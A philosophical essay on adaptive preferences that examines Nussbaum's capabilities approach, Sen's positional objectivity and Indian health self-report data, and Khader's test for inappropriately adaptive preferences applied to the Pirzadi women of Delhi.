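Under Hampton's procedure, the pleasure Jayamma's husband gets from his wages cannot make up for what she loses, but what she loses depends on what her legitimate interests are. If they are whatever she wants, and she does not mind the arrangement, perhaps she loses nothing. If they include rest and a fair share of the household's money, he is exploiting her, but this verdict depends on a view about what people should have. Hampton did not define legitimate interests in the essay, and Nussbaum seems right that the procedure cannot settle the case until someone does.

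However, Hampton would not need all ten capabilities. She could say that people have a legitimate interest in money and free time because these are useful for almost any plan. She could then condemn the marriage without settling whether contact with nature is a central good. Nussbaum admits she would not have concluded that property rights and the right to seek work are central unless women had said so in a procedure with features like Hampton's. So Nussbaum's list also depends on something like Hampton's procedure. This is a weaker conclusion than that the procedure is really a list.

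Nussbaum also uses Rabindranath Tagore's 1913 story "Haimanti" to argue against procedural tests. A young man loves his educated wife, but his parents begin to mistreat her when they discover her father is not rich. A doctor warns that she will become very ill unless she gets away from the family for a while. The young man's father refuses to let her go, and although the young man could leave with her, he does nothing and she dies. Nussbaum argues that the husband treats her as an equal in one sense, since he thinks tradition is too strong for either of them to resist.

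Hampton could answer that this is not equal treatment, because the tradition protects the husband's interests and leads to his wife's death. That seems correct, but it depends on counting death as a loss whatever the people involved think of it, so Nussbaum could call it a substantive judgement. Still, people can make that judgement without agreeing on a list of ten capabilities.

### People who do not want to go back

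Nussbaum uses people's desires to help discover what should be on the list, and as some reason to think that people could accept it. She trusts people's judgements about basic political principles more when they are free from intimidation and desperate poverty, are treated as equals, and can learn about the world.

These judgements have changed the list. Early versions included little about property, partly because Nussbaum associated property rights with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. In India, she found that women cared greatly about owning land in their own names. She decided that her thinking had been muddled and made property more prominent on the list. She added the item on other species because Scandinavian participants in the project insisted that no life without nature could be fully human. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item was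 a romantic distraction from people's suffering. Nussbaum has kept it but is less confident about it, because informed people still disagree.

Nussbaum also claims that people who gain the central capabilities do not want to go back. She says that women who learn to read enjoy it and would not choose to be illiterate again, and that much the same is true of health, political liberty and standing up to domestic violence. Elster treats reversibility as a sign that a preference is adaptive, so Nussbaum argues that the desire for these capabilities mostly looks learned rather than adaptive.

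Some women do give up jobs to return to the home, or go back to wearing the veil. Nussbaum replies that they are changing how they live without giving up the opportunity to live otherwise. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted no longer wearing the veil. When a political group asked Khala to support compulsory veiling for all Pakistani women, she strongly opposed it.

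This distinction is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test. A counterexample would now require women who had enjoyed all the central capabilities to choose, with full information and without intimidation, to deny them to every woman. Some women in Iran who had experienced these capabilities did seem to campaign for general restrictions. Nussbaum says they are very unlikely to have foreseen or wanted such a repressive regime. She may be right, but no reversal can count as a counterexample if it can always be explained by a lack of information.

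The evidence is also limited. Nussbaum relies mostly on women involved in programmes that promoted these changes, and one of her examples is a wife in another of Tagore's stories. Her evidence may leave out women who tried the programmes and disliked them. A reluctance to go back also does not show that something is a central good, because people who gain privileges are often reluctant to give them up too. Nussbaum expects powerful men to resist equality, at least in the first generation.

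Even so, the women in Andhra Pradesh had now lived with both the old habits and the new ones, so they could compare them. A sceptic who thinks the programme talked them into preferring cleanliness could check whether the women fell ill less often. If they did, their new opinion would deserve more trust than the old one.

### Regimes that produce their own support

Nussbaum raises a serious objection to giving desire any role. A regime that can shape what people want can cite their desires as proof that it is legitimate. A list of capabilities that people support might then be no better justified than the customs it replaces, because schools and public programmes would have taught them to support it.

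Nussbaum answers that desire has a structure that culture can blunt but not completely remove. She quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument can convince hungry and thirsty people that they are not. She thinks people's desires for food, health, security, mobility and the use of reason are relatively permanent, which is why regimes that frustrate them tend to be unstable. She concedes that the objection would be powerful if desires were entirely adaptive.

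This is most convincing about hunger and thirst. A ruler can persuade people to fast for a cause, but not to stop feeling hungry. But Nussbaum's own case from Andhra Pradesh shows how much culture can hide even about hunger. The women there were severely malnourished and apparently did not think they were. Someone can feel hungry every day and believe that everyone feels this way.

The evidence is weaker for other items on the list, such as political participation and owning property. If everyone had a strong and permanent desire for these things, it would be surprising that women's subordination has lasted so long in so many places. Nussbaum describes the regime in Iran as unstable because it thwarts central capabilities, but it was already two decades old when her book appeared. A permanent human desire for a good also does not include a desire for other people to have it, as with the young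 man in Tagore's story, who wants food and security for himself without wanting his wife to have the same freedom he has.

Nussbaum does not base her case on this structure. She points out that it includes aggression as well as the need for food, so people still have to judge which desires politics should satisfy. She also holds that even if someone could engineer people to be content with a very low standard of living, this would not settle what is good for them, because their deprivation would matter in itself. This is a better answer to engineered approval, since it does not assume that the engineering will fail. But it depends on her argument for the list of capabilities, and desires that a regime has produced cannot support that argument much.

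### Paternalism and who writes the list

Under Nussbaum's rule, a woman with a habituated preference against having the right to own land gets that right anyway, and her preference carries no weight. This sounds paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that people object to paternalism because they respect choice, and that protecting choice sometimes means preventing a majority from taking it away. A government can refuse to impose a religion and still require everyone to respect other people's freedom of worship. Similarly, it can give women the right to own land without making anyone buy any.

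This is a good reply to the charge that she would force people to live a particular way. But an opportunity can leave someone who did not want it worse off. If wives become free to take jobs, a husband's parents may press his wife to find one, and she can no longer answer that wives do not work. Nussbaum could say that the law should protect her from this pressure without denying jobs to other women. That is probably the right policy, but the wife has still lost something she valued, and her loss does not count under the rule if habit explains why she valued it.

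Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning About Well-Being*, discusses another objection, that Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. Nussbaum's use of women's testimony illustrates the worry. She changed the list when women in India said that they wanted land, but attributed Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay to habit. If she trusted women only when they agreed with her, their agreement would not support the list.

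Nussbaum decides whose testimony to trust by looking at whether people can speak freely and as equals. She did not already agree with the women who wanted land, and she presents the list as a proposal that anyone may challenge. But the conditions for trusting people come largely from the list itself, and she decided which testimony showed that the list was wrong. She accepts some circularity because she thinks people justify political principles by adjusting them and their particular judgements until the two fit together. This method is common in philosophy, but if one person makes all the adjustments, the result may be consistent and still reflect that person's prejudices.

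*A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* presents Jaggar's criticism that neither Nussbaum's argument from intuition nor her supporting appeal to procedure meets the standards for a global ethic. It proposes to justify the capabilities through discourse ethics, in which the test is roughly whether everyone affected could accept them in a free and equal discussion. This would give more people authority over the list. But if the women in Andhra Pradesh had held such a discussion before the programme arrived, they might not have mentioned clean water. Someone would first have had to decide what they needed to know and tell them about it.

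Jaggar also argues that Nussbaum and the political theorist Susan Okin unwittingly imply that local traditions are the main source of harm to women in poor countries, and that the role of Western theorists is to expose this harm. This matters for discounting preferences because an observer who focuses on how tradition has shaped women's minds may overlook other causes. For example, a village may lack clean water because the government never paid for a pipe, and its women may have stopped asking for one because their requests went unanswered.

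In reply to the charge of colonialism, Nussbaum cites Jawaharlal Nehru, who later became India's first prime minister. Writing in a British prison, he compared India under the British to a country house whose owners had the best rooms while Indians worked in the kitchen. He was surprised that most Indians had accepted this as natural and hoped at best for promotion within the house. Nehru used the idea of adapted preferences against colonial rule, so the idea itself is not colonial. But he was describing his own people, himself included, which gave him an authority that a visiting philosopher lacks. Vasanti once thought she had to put up with a violent husband, so she has some of the same authority when she tells other women that they need not.

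## Widows in Bengal, patients in Kerala and Bihar: Sen on health and the observer's position

In 1944, the year after a great famine in Bengal, investigators asked people there about their health. Many widowers (45.6%, according to Nussbaum) complained that their health was "indifferent", while hardly any widows (2.5%) did. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, gives no percentages but calls the contrast remarkable. His source was probably Lal and Seal's survey of Singur, a village near Calcutta. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, describe that survey as India's first public health survey.

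Sen doubts that the widows were far healthier, as the two groups' reports of their own health implied, because other evidence suggests that women in rural India were worse off than men. They died at higher rates from a few months after birth until somewhere between 35 and 40, and they did worse on diseases linked to poor nutrition. Yet they typically reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. Sen's explanation is that they had less education and had come to accept discomfort and illness as part of ordinary life.

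This is plausible, but the widows' answers alone are weak evidence for it. The widowers might really have been in worse health, perhaps because they had lost the person who cooked for and nursed them. Many of the widows were also probably over forty, whereas the mortality gap Sen cites concerns younger women. Someone would have had to examine both groups to find out which was misjudging its health.

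Sen's test is substantive, but it assumes much less than Nussbaum's list. It compares what people report about their health with other evidence about it. Someone who rejects most of Nussbaum's ten capabilities can still use the test if they agree that illness and early death are bad.

### Judgements that depend on where one stands

Thomas Nagel held that a view is more objective the less it relies on the viewer's own makeup and place in the world. Sen finds this helpful but incomplete, since everyone observes from somewhere. How a thing looks from a given position is a fact that others can check by taking the same position. For example, anyone on earth can confirm that the moon looks small from there. Sen calls such a judgement positionally objective. A subjective judgement comes from the person's own mind, and others in the same position need not share it. Sen gives the example of an honest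 racist who is convinced that members of some race have terrible defects but has never tried to observe them.

A positionally objective judgement can still be false. *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity* (Dumitru 2018) retells Sen's case of a professor who cannot see well enough to know that a student in the last row is cheating. If she reports that everyone behaved, she is wrong, but anyone with her eyesight at her desk would have reported the same. In a 1993 article, Sen called a belief that is positionally objective but mistaken an "objective illusion", a term he took from Marxist philosophy.

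A trans-positional assessment can correct the professor by comparing what people see from several positions. Suppose the student in the next seat saw notes hidden under the cheat's exam paper. His report explains why the professor missed them, since she could not have seen them from where she sat, but her report cannot explain what he saw. Sen suggests that an observation may deserve priority when it explains the others in this way. He does not promise that comparing positions will always produce an answer, or only one.

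Sen also thinks people can be right to act on a positional judgement. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and covers it with her hand. Anyone who has to bet without seeing the coin should treat heads and tails as equally likely, even though the friend knows how it landed. But someone who wants to know the result should ask her.

A widow who has never seen a doctor, and whose neighbours all have the same cough, may be as sensible in saying that she is well as the person betting on the coin. To discount her report, a doctor only has to be better placed to assess her lungs. He need not think that she is irrational or that her judgement is not her own. This test is therefore less insulting than one that faults her reasoning or her autonomy, though she might still resent the doctor for not believing her.

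### What belongs to a position?

A frightened man sees someone carrying a rolled umbrella and takes it for a gun. Sen says that whether his belief is positionally objective depends on how fully one describes his position. If the description includes his terror, others can understand why anyone in that state would see a gun. If it includes only the distance and the good light, most people in his position would see an umbrella, so his belief is not positionally objective.

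Every observation becomes objective from the observer's position if that position is described in enough detail. Sen accepts this, but he thinks that people usually describe positions less completely. He considers societies that reserve certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women are worse at those jobs. This belief could be positionally objective if the description of the position included a person's schooling, upbringing and tendency to conform. But it is not objective from the position of just living in such a society, because people there can reach the opposite view.

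Sen says the same about rural Indian women who have no sense of being worse off than men. Researchers who surveyed these women about inequality between the sexes typically found no strong feeling that anything was unfair. Some commentators concluded that there was no real inequality, and even that asking about it introduced an alien idea into a harmonious way of life. Sen replies that the women's view is objective only from a very narrowly described position, not from the general position of being a rural Indian woman. Someone from the same village could therefore criticize the inequality.

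This reply helps with the complaint that foreign theorists impose their standards on local women. It leaves the line between a position and a personal quirk unclear, though, and the widows could fall on either side. Someone deciding whether to discount a report often doesn't need to settle this. They need to know whether people like the widow would have given much the same answer if they had been ill, whatever the reason.

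Some anthropologists observed that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer it by describing how her family was doing. They concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply to her. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, answers that being ill or undernourished is bad for her whether or not she thinks in those terms. He adds that such attitudes help sustain inequality. In his model of the household, members gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains, and a woman who attaches less value to her own well-being tends to end up with a worse share.

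### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen's best-known comparison is between Indian states. In the early 1990s, life expectancy in Kerala, in the far south, was more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57. Kerala also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, two poor northern states, had very little reported illness and extremely high death rates. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen compared India with the United States, disease by disease. People in Kerala reported most illnesses more often than other Indians did, and Americans reported them more often still.

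A ranking based on these reports of illness would make the United States the least healthy of the three, followed by Kerala, with Bihar and Uttar Pradesh among the healthiest places of all. Sen (2002) repeated the argument for doctors in *Health*, warning that self-reported illness can be extremely misleading. By then, life expectancy in Kerala had reached about 74.

Sen attributes the pattern to literacy and health care. Kerala had much higher literacy than the rest of India and the most extensive public health facilities. People who see doctors regularly become healthier and learn more about what is wrong with them. For example, a man in Kerala with high blood pressure might find out at a clinic, take pills and report a chronic illness in every survey until he dies at 75, while a man in Bihar with the same condition might feel fine, report nothing and die of a stroke at 55.

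But these two men also suggest that a place that prevents early deaths may really have more sick people at any given time. The first man lives another twenty years in Kerala and is ill throughout, so his reports are accurate. Such a place will also have more old people, and Dilip's 2002 study of Kerala, as summarised by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that people over 60 had more than four times the odds of reporting an ailment as the comparison age group. Life expectancy therefore shows that reported illness is a bad way of ranking states by how long people live, but not how much of the gap in reported illness comes from people in Bihar failing to report illnesses they have.

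Srinivasan and colleagues found that this pattern has lasted. In national surveys, people in Kerala reported the most illness in both 1973–74 and 2014, in towns and in villages, while Bihar stayed near the bottom in rural areas. But sick people had been ill longest in Bihar and other poor northern states, and Kerala was among the places where they had been ill for the shortest time. This could be because people in Bihar mentioned only serious illnesses, or because their illnesses went untreated.

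A similar puzzle appears over time. Between 1995–96 and 2014, the number of people reporting a recent ailment rose from 54 to 118 per 1,000 in Indian towns and from 55 to 89 in villages. Indians were living longer during these years, so it seems unlikely that their health was collapsing. The official report suggested that people had become more conscious of their health. Srinivasan and colleagues call this speculation, since the earlier survey ran for a whole year and the later one only from January to June, and illness varies with the season. *Emerging trends and patterns of self-reported morbidity in India* also allows for reporting bias, but finds that reports of heart and circulatory disease rose almost sevenfold, and some of that rise may well be real.

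### Do less educated people report less illness?

Many researchers took Sen to mean that disadvantaged people in general fail to notice or report their illnesses. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested this within India. They reasoned that if it were true, educated people should report more illness than uneducated people, or at least as much.

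Subramanian and colleagues used three large national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004 and four measures of health, including whether people had been sick in the last fifteen days and whether they rated their health as poor. On all four, people with no education reported worse health than the most educated. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, uneducated people had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the last fifteen days as people educated beyond secondary school, and about 1.5 times the odds of reporting it in the past year. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports.

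Srinivasan and colleagues found much the same in the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people. The odds of reporting a recent ailment were 0.59 times as high for people educated beyond secondary school as for illiterate people, and slightly lower for men than for women. Women were therefore not generally silent about illness seventy years later, though this does not contradict the contrast Sen found in the 1944 data.

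These results refute the simple claim that deprivation makes people report less illness than better-off people do. But people without schooling could under-report heavily and still report more illness than graduates. Suppose 40 out of every 100 people without schooling are ill and half of them say so, while 15 out of every 100 graduates are ill and all of them say so. The survey will record 20 sick people in the first group and 15 in the second. It will correctly show that people without schooling are sicker, but it will show a gap of 5 when the true gap is 25.

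The results are also compatible with Sen's comparison between states. Suppose 30% of people without schooling in Kerala report an illness and 20% of graduates do, while in Bihar the figures are 10% and 5%. Within each state, less educated people report more illness. But Kerala still reports more illness than Bihar, even though more of Kerala's people are educated.

This could happen because schooling differs between neighbours, while clinics and common ideas about illness vary more from place to place. An illiterate woman in Kerala may live near a health centre and have a literate daughter who tells her that her tiredness is not normal. A graduate in Bihar may have no clinic nearby and friends who regard the same tiredness as part of life. Sen explained Kerala's reports by its public facilities as well as its literacy, so the relevant position may depend more on where a person lives than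 on her individual characteristics. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from the state figures that a poor person's report deserves less trust than her richer neighbour's.

Dilip found that even within Kerala, people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest. He suspected that access to care was creating artificial differences, which is close to what Sen says about differences between states.

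### Giving people the same illness to judge

Researchers can learn directly how people use a rating scale by having everyone rate the same case. Chen and Mahal, in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, describe one such method, anchoring vignettes, which Gary King and colleagues proposed and the World Health Organization tried out. Researchers describe a fictional person, such as one who gets out of breath climbing a single flight of stairs, and ask people to rate that person's health and their own. If villagers call the breathlessness mild and townspeople call it severe, the researchers can adjust each group's self-ratings to account for the difference.

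The adjustment works only if people judge the fictional person by the standard they apply to themselves, and the women Sen worries about may not. A widow might think that a breathless stranger needs a doctor but that her own breathlessness is not worth mentioning. Vignettes could detect a low standard for everyone's health, but not a lower standard for her own.

In a related 2023 study, *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues interviewed 2,311 adults in five Indian states and asked each to value ten imaginary states of health. For each one, people compared ten years in that state, which might involve severe pain and some trouble walking, to a shorter life in perfect health. The interviewers changed the length of the healthy life until the person found the two equally good. If someone thought six healthy years were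 as good as ten years in pain, that state got a value of 0.6.

Rich and poor people gave nearly the same answers, averaging 0.152 in the lowest fifth by income and 0.161 in the highest. Men averaged 0.149 and women 0.150, and education made no clear difference. Jyani and colleagues concluded that positional objectivity plays no role, and that differences in the illness rich and poor people report reflect real differences in their health.

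That conclusion goes too far, because the interviewers told people what was wrong with the imaginary patient. Sen's main point about Bihar is that people there may not know what is wrong with them. Someone can consider severe anaemia terrible and have no idea that she has it. The study shows that poor people regard a described illness as at least as bad as rich people do, which counts against one version of the adaptation story. But it doesn't test whether people recognize their own illnesses, which is where Sen thinks most of the trouble arises.

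The study also found that, after adjusting for the severity of the illness and other differences between people, those in Tamil Nadu gave values 0.201 lower than those in Haryana. That is almost half the difference between a very mild state of health and a mild one. In the 2014 survey, Tamil Nadu was also among the states that reported the most illness, and Haryana among those that reported the least. Two states are weak evidence, and interviewers or translations could have affected the answers. But translation cannot explain all the differences between states, since Haryana and Uttar Pradesh are both Hindi-speaking and their values differed by 0.109. If people in some states take the same illness more seriously, that looks like an effect of position, whatever the cause.

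Chen and Mahal used a 1995–96 survey that included about 34,000 Indians aged 60 and over. Respondents rated their own health and answered specific questions about hospital stays, chronic diseases and disabilities, such as being unable to count the fingers on a hand ten feet away in daylight. Chen and Mahal tested whether people who gave similar answers to the specific questions rated their overall health differently depending on who they were and where they lived.

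They found that the region a woman lived in generally affected how she rated her health, but found little sign that education or sex made a difference within a region. This fits the idea that people learn what counts as good health from where they live. It is also some evidence against treating women's ratings with special suspicion, at least among older people in the 1990s.

But Chen and Mahal explain that their method cannot distinguish a real difference in health from a uniform shift in how a group rates its health. Such a shift occurs when women in one group need more to be wrong with them, by the same amount at each step, before they choose a lower rating. If widows put up with more ill health at every step, their ratings would look like those of healthier women.

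### Testing the same people

Onur and Velamuri (2018) avoided this problem in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* by comparing people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people. They found that self-reports substantially understated the prevalence of hypertension and lung disease, two of the main causes of death in India.

This is better evidence of under-reporting than any comparison between states, because it does not require guessing how healthy people really are. But it is not evidence of adaptation. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so people who would hate to have it can go years without knowing they do. The widows, as Sen describes them, felt unwell and thought it was normal. A test result is a reason to discount both reports, but only the widows' report is evidence about their preferences. Treating the two as the same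 would overstate how common adaptation is.

Self-reports are still useful despite these findings. In the 2014 survey, older people who could not move about freely had about eleven times the odds of rating their health as poor, so the ratings clearly reflect real differences in health. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that in most studies people's ratings of their own health helped to predict who would die, even after researchers accounted for other information. People notice changes in themselves that a doctor may miss. They are also the final authority on some conditions, such as pain, which, as Sen points out, a doctor can hardly diagnose in someone who feels none.

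### An outside measure and somewhere to take it from

To discount a contented report in Sen's way, an observer needs evidence about the person's condition that does not depend on her contentment. Deaths are the clearest case. Sen noted in 1987 that India had 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. With Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. An observer can see from these figures that something was wrong without asking women whether they feel neglected.

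Even a count of deaths can depend on the position of the person counting. After the Bengal famine, a researcher called Das asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and found that more men than women had. Sen explains that this was misleading because the relief authorities were suspicious of able-bodied men, so a high proportion of the people in the food queues were women. A woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, because she has a husband, so she is more likely to have lost a man. More complete records suggested that the famine had killed men and women in about the usual proportions.

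Das had made an honest mistake that anyone asking questions in that queue could have made. Sen corrected it by working out how the queue had affected the answers and comparing them with records collected elsewhere, rather than by finding an observer without a position.

Health surveys have a similar but less obvious problem. In India, the head of the household usually answers for everyone, so a "self-reported" illness may be one that a son has noticed in his mother. In the 2014 survey, the odds of having an ailment recorded were about 1.7 times as high for people who answered for themselves as for those who had someone else answer for them. A widow who never complains to her son will look healthy in the results, even if she would have told an interviewer the truth.

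The person with the outside measure can be a local nurse or a neighbour who has moved away and come back, but she needs to be free of whatever made the others content. If a government persuaded people that they were well and also wrote the death certificates, comparing people's reports of their health with the certificates would reveal nothing. Deceiving the people who keep the records as well as the people in them is harder, though a government that controls both might manage it.

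Health suits this test especially well, because people who disagree about almost everything else agree that dying at forty is bad. Sen suggests that a similar analysis applies to richer countries, where women may do more of the housework and have fewer chances of a full-time job. But if a wife does thirty hours of housework a week, her husband does five, and she thinks this is fair, even an accurate record of their hours will not show that she is wrong. Showing that requires a view about what she is entitled to, which Nussbaum tried to provide.

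## Women who bargain within oppression: Khader's test and relational accounts

Unlike the widows in Bengal, who may not have known that they were ill, the women of the Pirzadi, a Sufi Muslim community in Delhi, know very well what they lose through their customs. Their families look after the shrine of the saint Nizamuddin Auliya and, according to The Daily Star's *Trapped in the darkness of purdah*, claim descent from his relatives and disciples. The women live in purdah, mostly staying secluded at home and wearing a burqa in public. According to The Book Review's *Purdah, Plus, Minus, and Status Quo*, they describe this life with a Hindi proverb about frogs in a well, which Patricia Jeffery used as the title of her book about them.

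Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, lists their complaints. The burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather. They cannot see properly in it and trip into drains. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. Purdah has also limited their schooling and their freedom to shop or visit relatives, and has kept them ignorant of much that happens around them.

But many of them want to wear the burqa. For some it is part of who they are, and going without it would be more uncomfortable than wearing it in the heat. They care about their reputation and what the family elders think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds, quoting Narayan, that they see veiling as a sign of modesty and of their superior standing among Muslim women. The burqa also has practical uses. A woman in a hurry can wear it over her old housework clothes. Because her husband would not recognise her in the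 street, she can also tell him she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema with a friend.

Narayan uses the Pirzadi women to reject two common pictures of women in distant cultures. One is the "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because someone forces her to. The other is the "dupe of patriarchy", who accepts everything her culture tells her. Narayan says the Pirzadi women instead bargain with patriarchy. They choose a bundle that contains some things they want and some they do not, because they lack the power to choose only the parts they want. She also suggests that blatant pressure can leave people more realistic about their choices than subtle pressure does. Some women she knew in India gave in to strong pressure to accept an arranged marriage, and she judged that they knew quite well what they were agreeing to.

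The best available bargain can still be a bad one. If a town has only one employer, a worker may take the job knowing exactly how poor the pay is. Her choice is good evidence that the job is better for her than unemployment, but not that the pay is fair. Similarly, a Pirzadi woman's choice to veil is good evidence that veiling is better for her than defying her family, and an observer has no reason to discount that evidence. Khader's test is meant to help with the separate question of whether her life in purdah is a good one.

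### Khader's definition

Khader set out her test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which Ann Cudd reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Khader is writing for public institutions that try to improve the lives of poor and oppressed people, especially women in the global South. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life.
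2. The person formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. Others believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

Elster thought that adaptive preferences were irrational and formed unconsciously. Khader rejects both claims, so on her account someone can have an inappropriately adaptive preference for good reasons and know why she has it. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause these preferences, because she does not want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

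One of her cases is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, despite the risk of catching HIV, because refusing would anger him. At first sight, her preference for unprotected sex meets all three conditions. HIV seriously threatens basic flourishing. She formed the preference while depending on her husband for income and physical safety. If she had her own money and nobody could hurt her, she would very likely insist on a condom.

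Khader thinks an observer who reasons this way misdescribes the woman's preference. The woman accepts the risk of HIV to keep her income and safety, which are also parts of flourishing, not because she likes unprotected sex or fails to stand up for herself. Khader warns against treating flourishing as a single quantity, because people may have to give up one part of it to protect another. Cudd finds the example odd. She thinks one could easily regard physical security as the crucial part of flourishing here. The woman would then simply be choosing the lesser of two immediate evils, since she might die of HIV later but of hunger or assault much sooner.

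Khader holds that people can act rationally on inappropriately adaptive preferences, and that institutions should then try to change only the conditions. Cudd replies that in such cases nothing is wrong with the preference, only with the choice the person has to make. It is unclear why anyone should call such a preference adaptive. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* makes a similar objection to Khader's taxonomy, using the case of a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realises that the girl must marry a financially stable man to survive. The paper would reserve the term "adaptive preference" for psychological traits and exclude forced trade-offs like this one.

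That seems right about what the mother wants, since nobody needs to discount her preference after hearing her reasons. But a visitor who sees only the marriage does not yet know her reasons. A broad category is useful at that stage, as long as the visitor treats it as a reason to ask questions, not a diagnosis.

The three conditions give less uniform results for the Pirzadi. An uncomfortable garment hardly prevents a woman from living a minimally good life, but never learning to read might. Her dependence on male relatives and her lack of schooling suggest she formed her preferences under fairly poor conditions. Whether she would change them depends on why she has them. A woman who veils to please her husband's parents might stop if they no longer cared. Another might go on veiling proudly and still want her daughters to go to university. Her preference for the burqa would pass the test,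 but any willingness she once had to go without education would not.

### Why Khader does not blame a lack of autonomy

Khader considers three procedural theories of autonomy and rejects each as a way of identifying these preferences, finding it intuitively implausible, unsuited to development work or morally objectionable. Many of the Pirzadi, for example, have reflected on purdah and can explain its drawbacks and benefits better than most visitors could, so a content-neutral test that counts the deferential wife as autonomous would count them as autonomous too. That judgement may be correct, but it does not help an institution find out whether they need anything.

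Khader also rejects theories on which the content of a preference can make it non-autonomous. She worries that an institution using such a theory would encourage people simply to abandon their systems of value. She also thinks that calling someone non-autonomous locates the problem in the person's attitudes rather than in the deprivation that imposed the preference.

Cudd objects that this argument draws a conclusion about what is true from premises about what it is good or useful to say. People may lack autonomy even if it is wrong to urge them to give up their culture. Cudd also thinks Khader's view makes oppressed people more dependent on outsiders, because if a lack of autonomy is not the problem, they cannot improve their situation by developing their own capacity for autonomy.

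Cudd is right that a label can be both insulting and accurate. But Khader needs to show only that an institution can decide whether to offer help without determining whether the person is fully autonomous. She does not need the stronger claim that everyone with such a preference is fully autonomous.

Khader also thinks that oppressed people fail to want what is good for them only in some respects. She attributes to Nussbaum, Sen and others the view that this failure is general. Cudd doubts that these theorists overlooked its selectivity, but she agrees that it matters. The Pirzadi woman who slips off to the cinema under her burqa, for example, feels entitled to some enjoyment of her own, even if she has never asked for more schooling. Khader thinks an institution should look for this kind of resistance and build on it.

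### From suspicion to a joint decision

Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others whether or not people prefer them, and that public institutions may promote the better ones. Khader adds that institutions must work with the people they are meant to help to decide what counts as better and how to bring it about.

Suppose an official visits a community and finds that most girls leave school at age ten and that their mothers approve. She suspects that this is inconsistent with basic flourishing, so she asks the mothers what the girls do instead, what would happen if they stayed in school and what the mothers hope for them. She also has to explain her own view and be willing to change it. She and the mothers then decide together whether anything should change and how.

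Three kinds of answer could clear the mothers' preference, each corresponding to a mistake Khader warns observers against. The mothers may say that they would love their daughters to stay at school, but the nearest secondary school is twenty miles away. In that case they never preferred less schooling, and the official mistook a lack of options for a fact about their psychology. They may say that girls get attacked on the walk to school, so as mothers they are trading education for safety. Or they may show her that the girls are learning mathematics and literature from an aunt at home, so what looked like deprivation is an unfamiliar way of educating them.

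If the mothers give either of the first two answers, their judgment is no longer suspect, but their conditions still are. The official has good reason to ask for a nearer school or a safer road, and no reason to lecture anyone about the value of education. The third answer may mean that nothing needs to change. If none of these answers fits and the mothers say only that girls do not need to read, the suspicion remains, and the official has to discuss their reasons with them.

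This procedure explains why Khader leaves flourishing so vague. Nussbaum starts from a list of ten capabilities, whereas Khader thinks an institution needs only a minimal idea of a good life that people in very different cultures could accept. The people concerned then make it more precise. She hopes this will answer the charge of imperialism, since everyone can start from common ground, for example that hunger and untreated disease are bad, without first agreeing about marriage or religion.

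But this vagueness also has a drawback. Everyone can agree that starvation is incompatible with flourishing, but the hard questions about the Pirzadi concern schooling, freedom of movement and independence from men. If the minimal idea includes these things, it becomes less minimal. If it leaves them for the women to decide, then women who have never had them will help decide whether they matter. Khader can reply that the women will hear about alternatives as they decide, and that the official must contribute her own views. This is better than a simple poll, but it makes the result depend on how well the official listens and how persuasive she is.

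The method avoids much of what critics fear from this kind of interference. Narayan opposes laws that force women to unveil because, like laws that force them to veil, they expose women to police violence. She asks readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while scrubbing it off. Her minimal standard of autonomy is meant to prevent such policies, but she does not object to education and jobs that give women more room to bargain. Khader's official would offer something of that kind. In *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and “Other” Women’s Power* (2017), Khader resists the idea that recognising these women's agency requires staying silent about their oppression.

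Joint deliberation works best if people want to flourish after thinking about it. Khader admits that some do not, and regards them as the difficult cases for her theory. Cudd suggests that Khader could deal with these cases by looking at how such preferences harm other people. This suggestion would apply to the Pirzadi too. If most families value veiling as a mark of superior standing, a neighbour who goes out unveiled loses standing that she might otherwise have kept. Her preference may be sound, but the other women's choices make it harder to act on.

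Khader's third condition also fails to cover someone who has adapted so thoroughly that nobody thinks she would ever change. Her preference therefore does not count as inappropriately adaptive, however badly she lives. Khader's official could still offer her food or medicine, but could no longer say that she would want it in better conditions. Anyone who deliberately produced approval would presumably try to make it this lasting.

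### Power, norms and options

Relational accounts of autonomy consider people's relationships and social position as well as their thoughts and feelings. On Marina Oshana's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, a person is autonomous only if she has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter most to the direction of her life. Oshana thinks serfs lacked autonomy because their lord controlled the routine parts of their lives, whatever they thought about it. She says the deferential wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, and that it makes no difference whether she wants to be.

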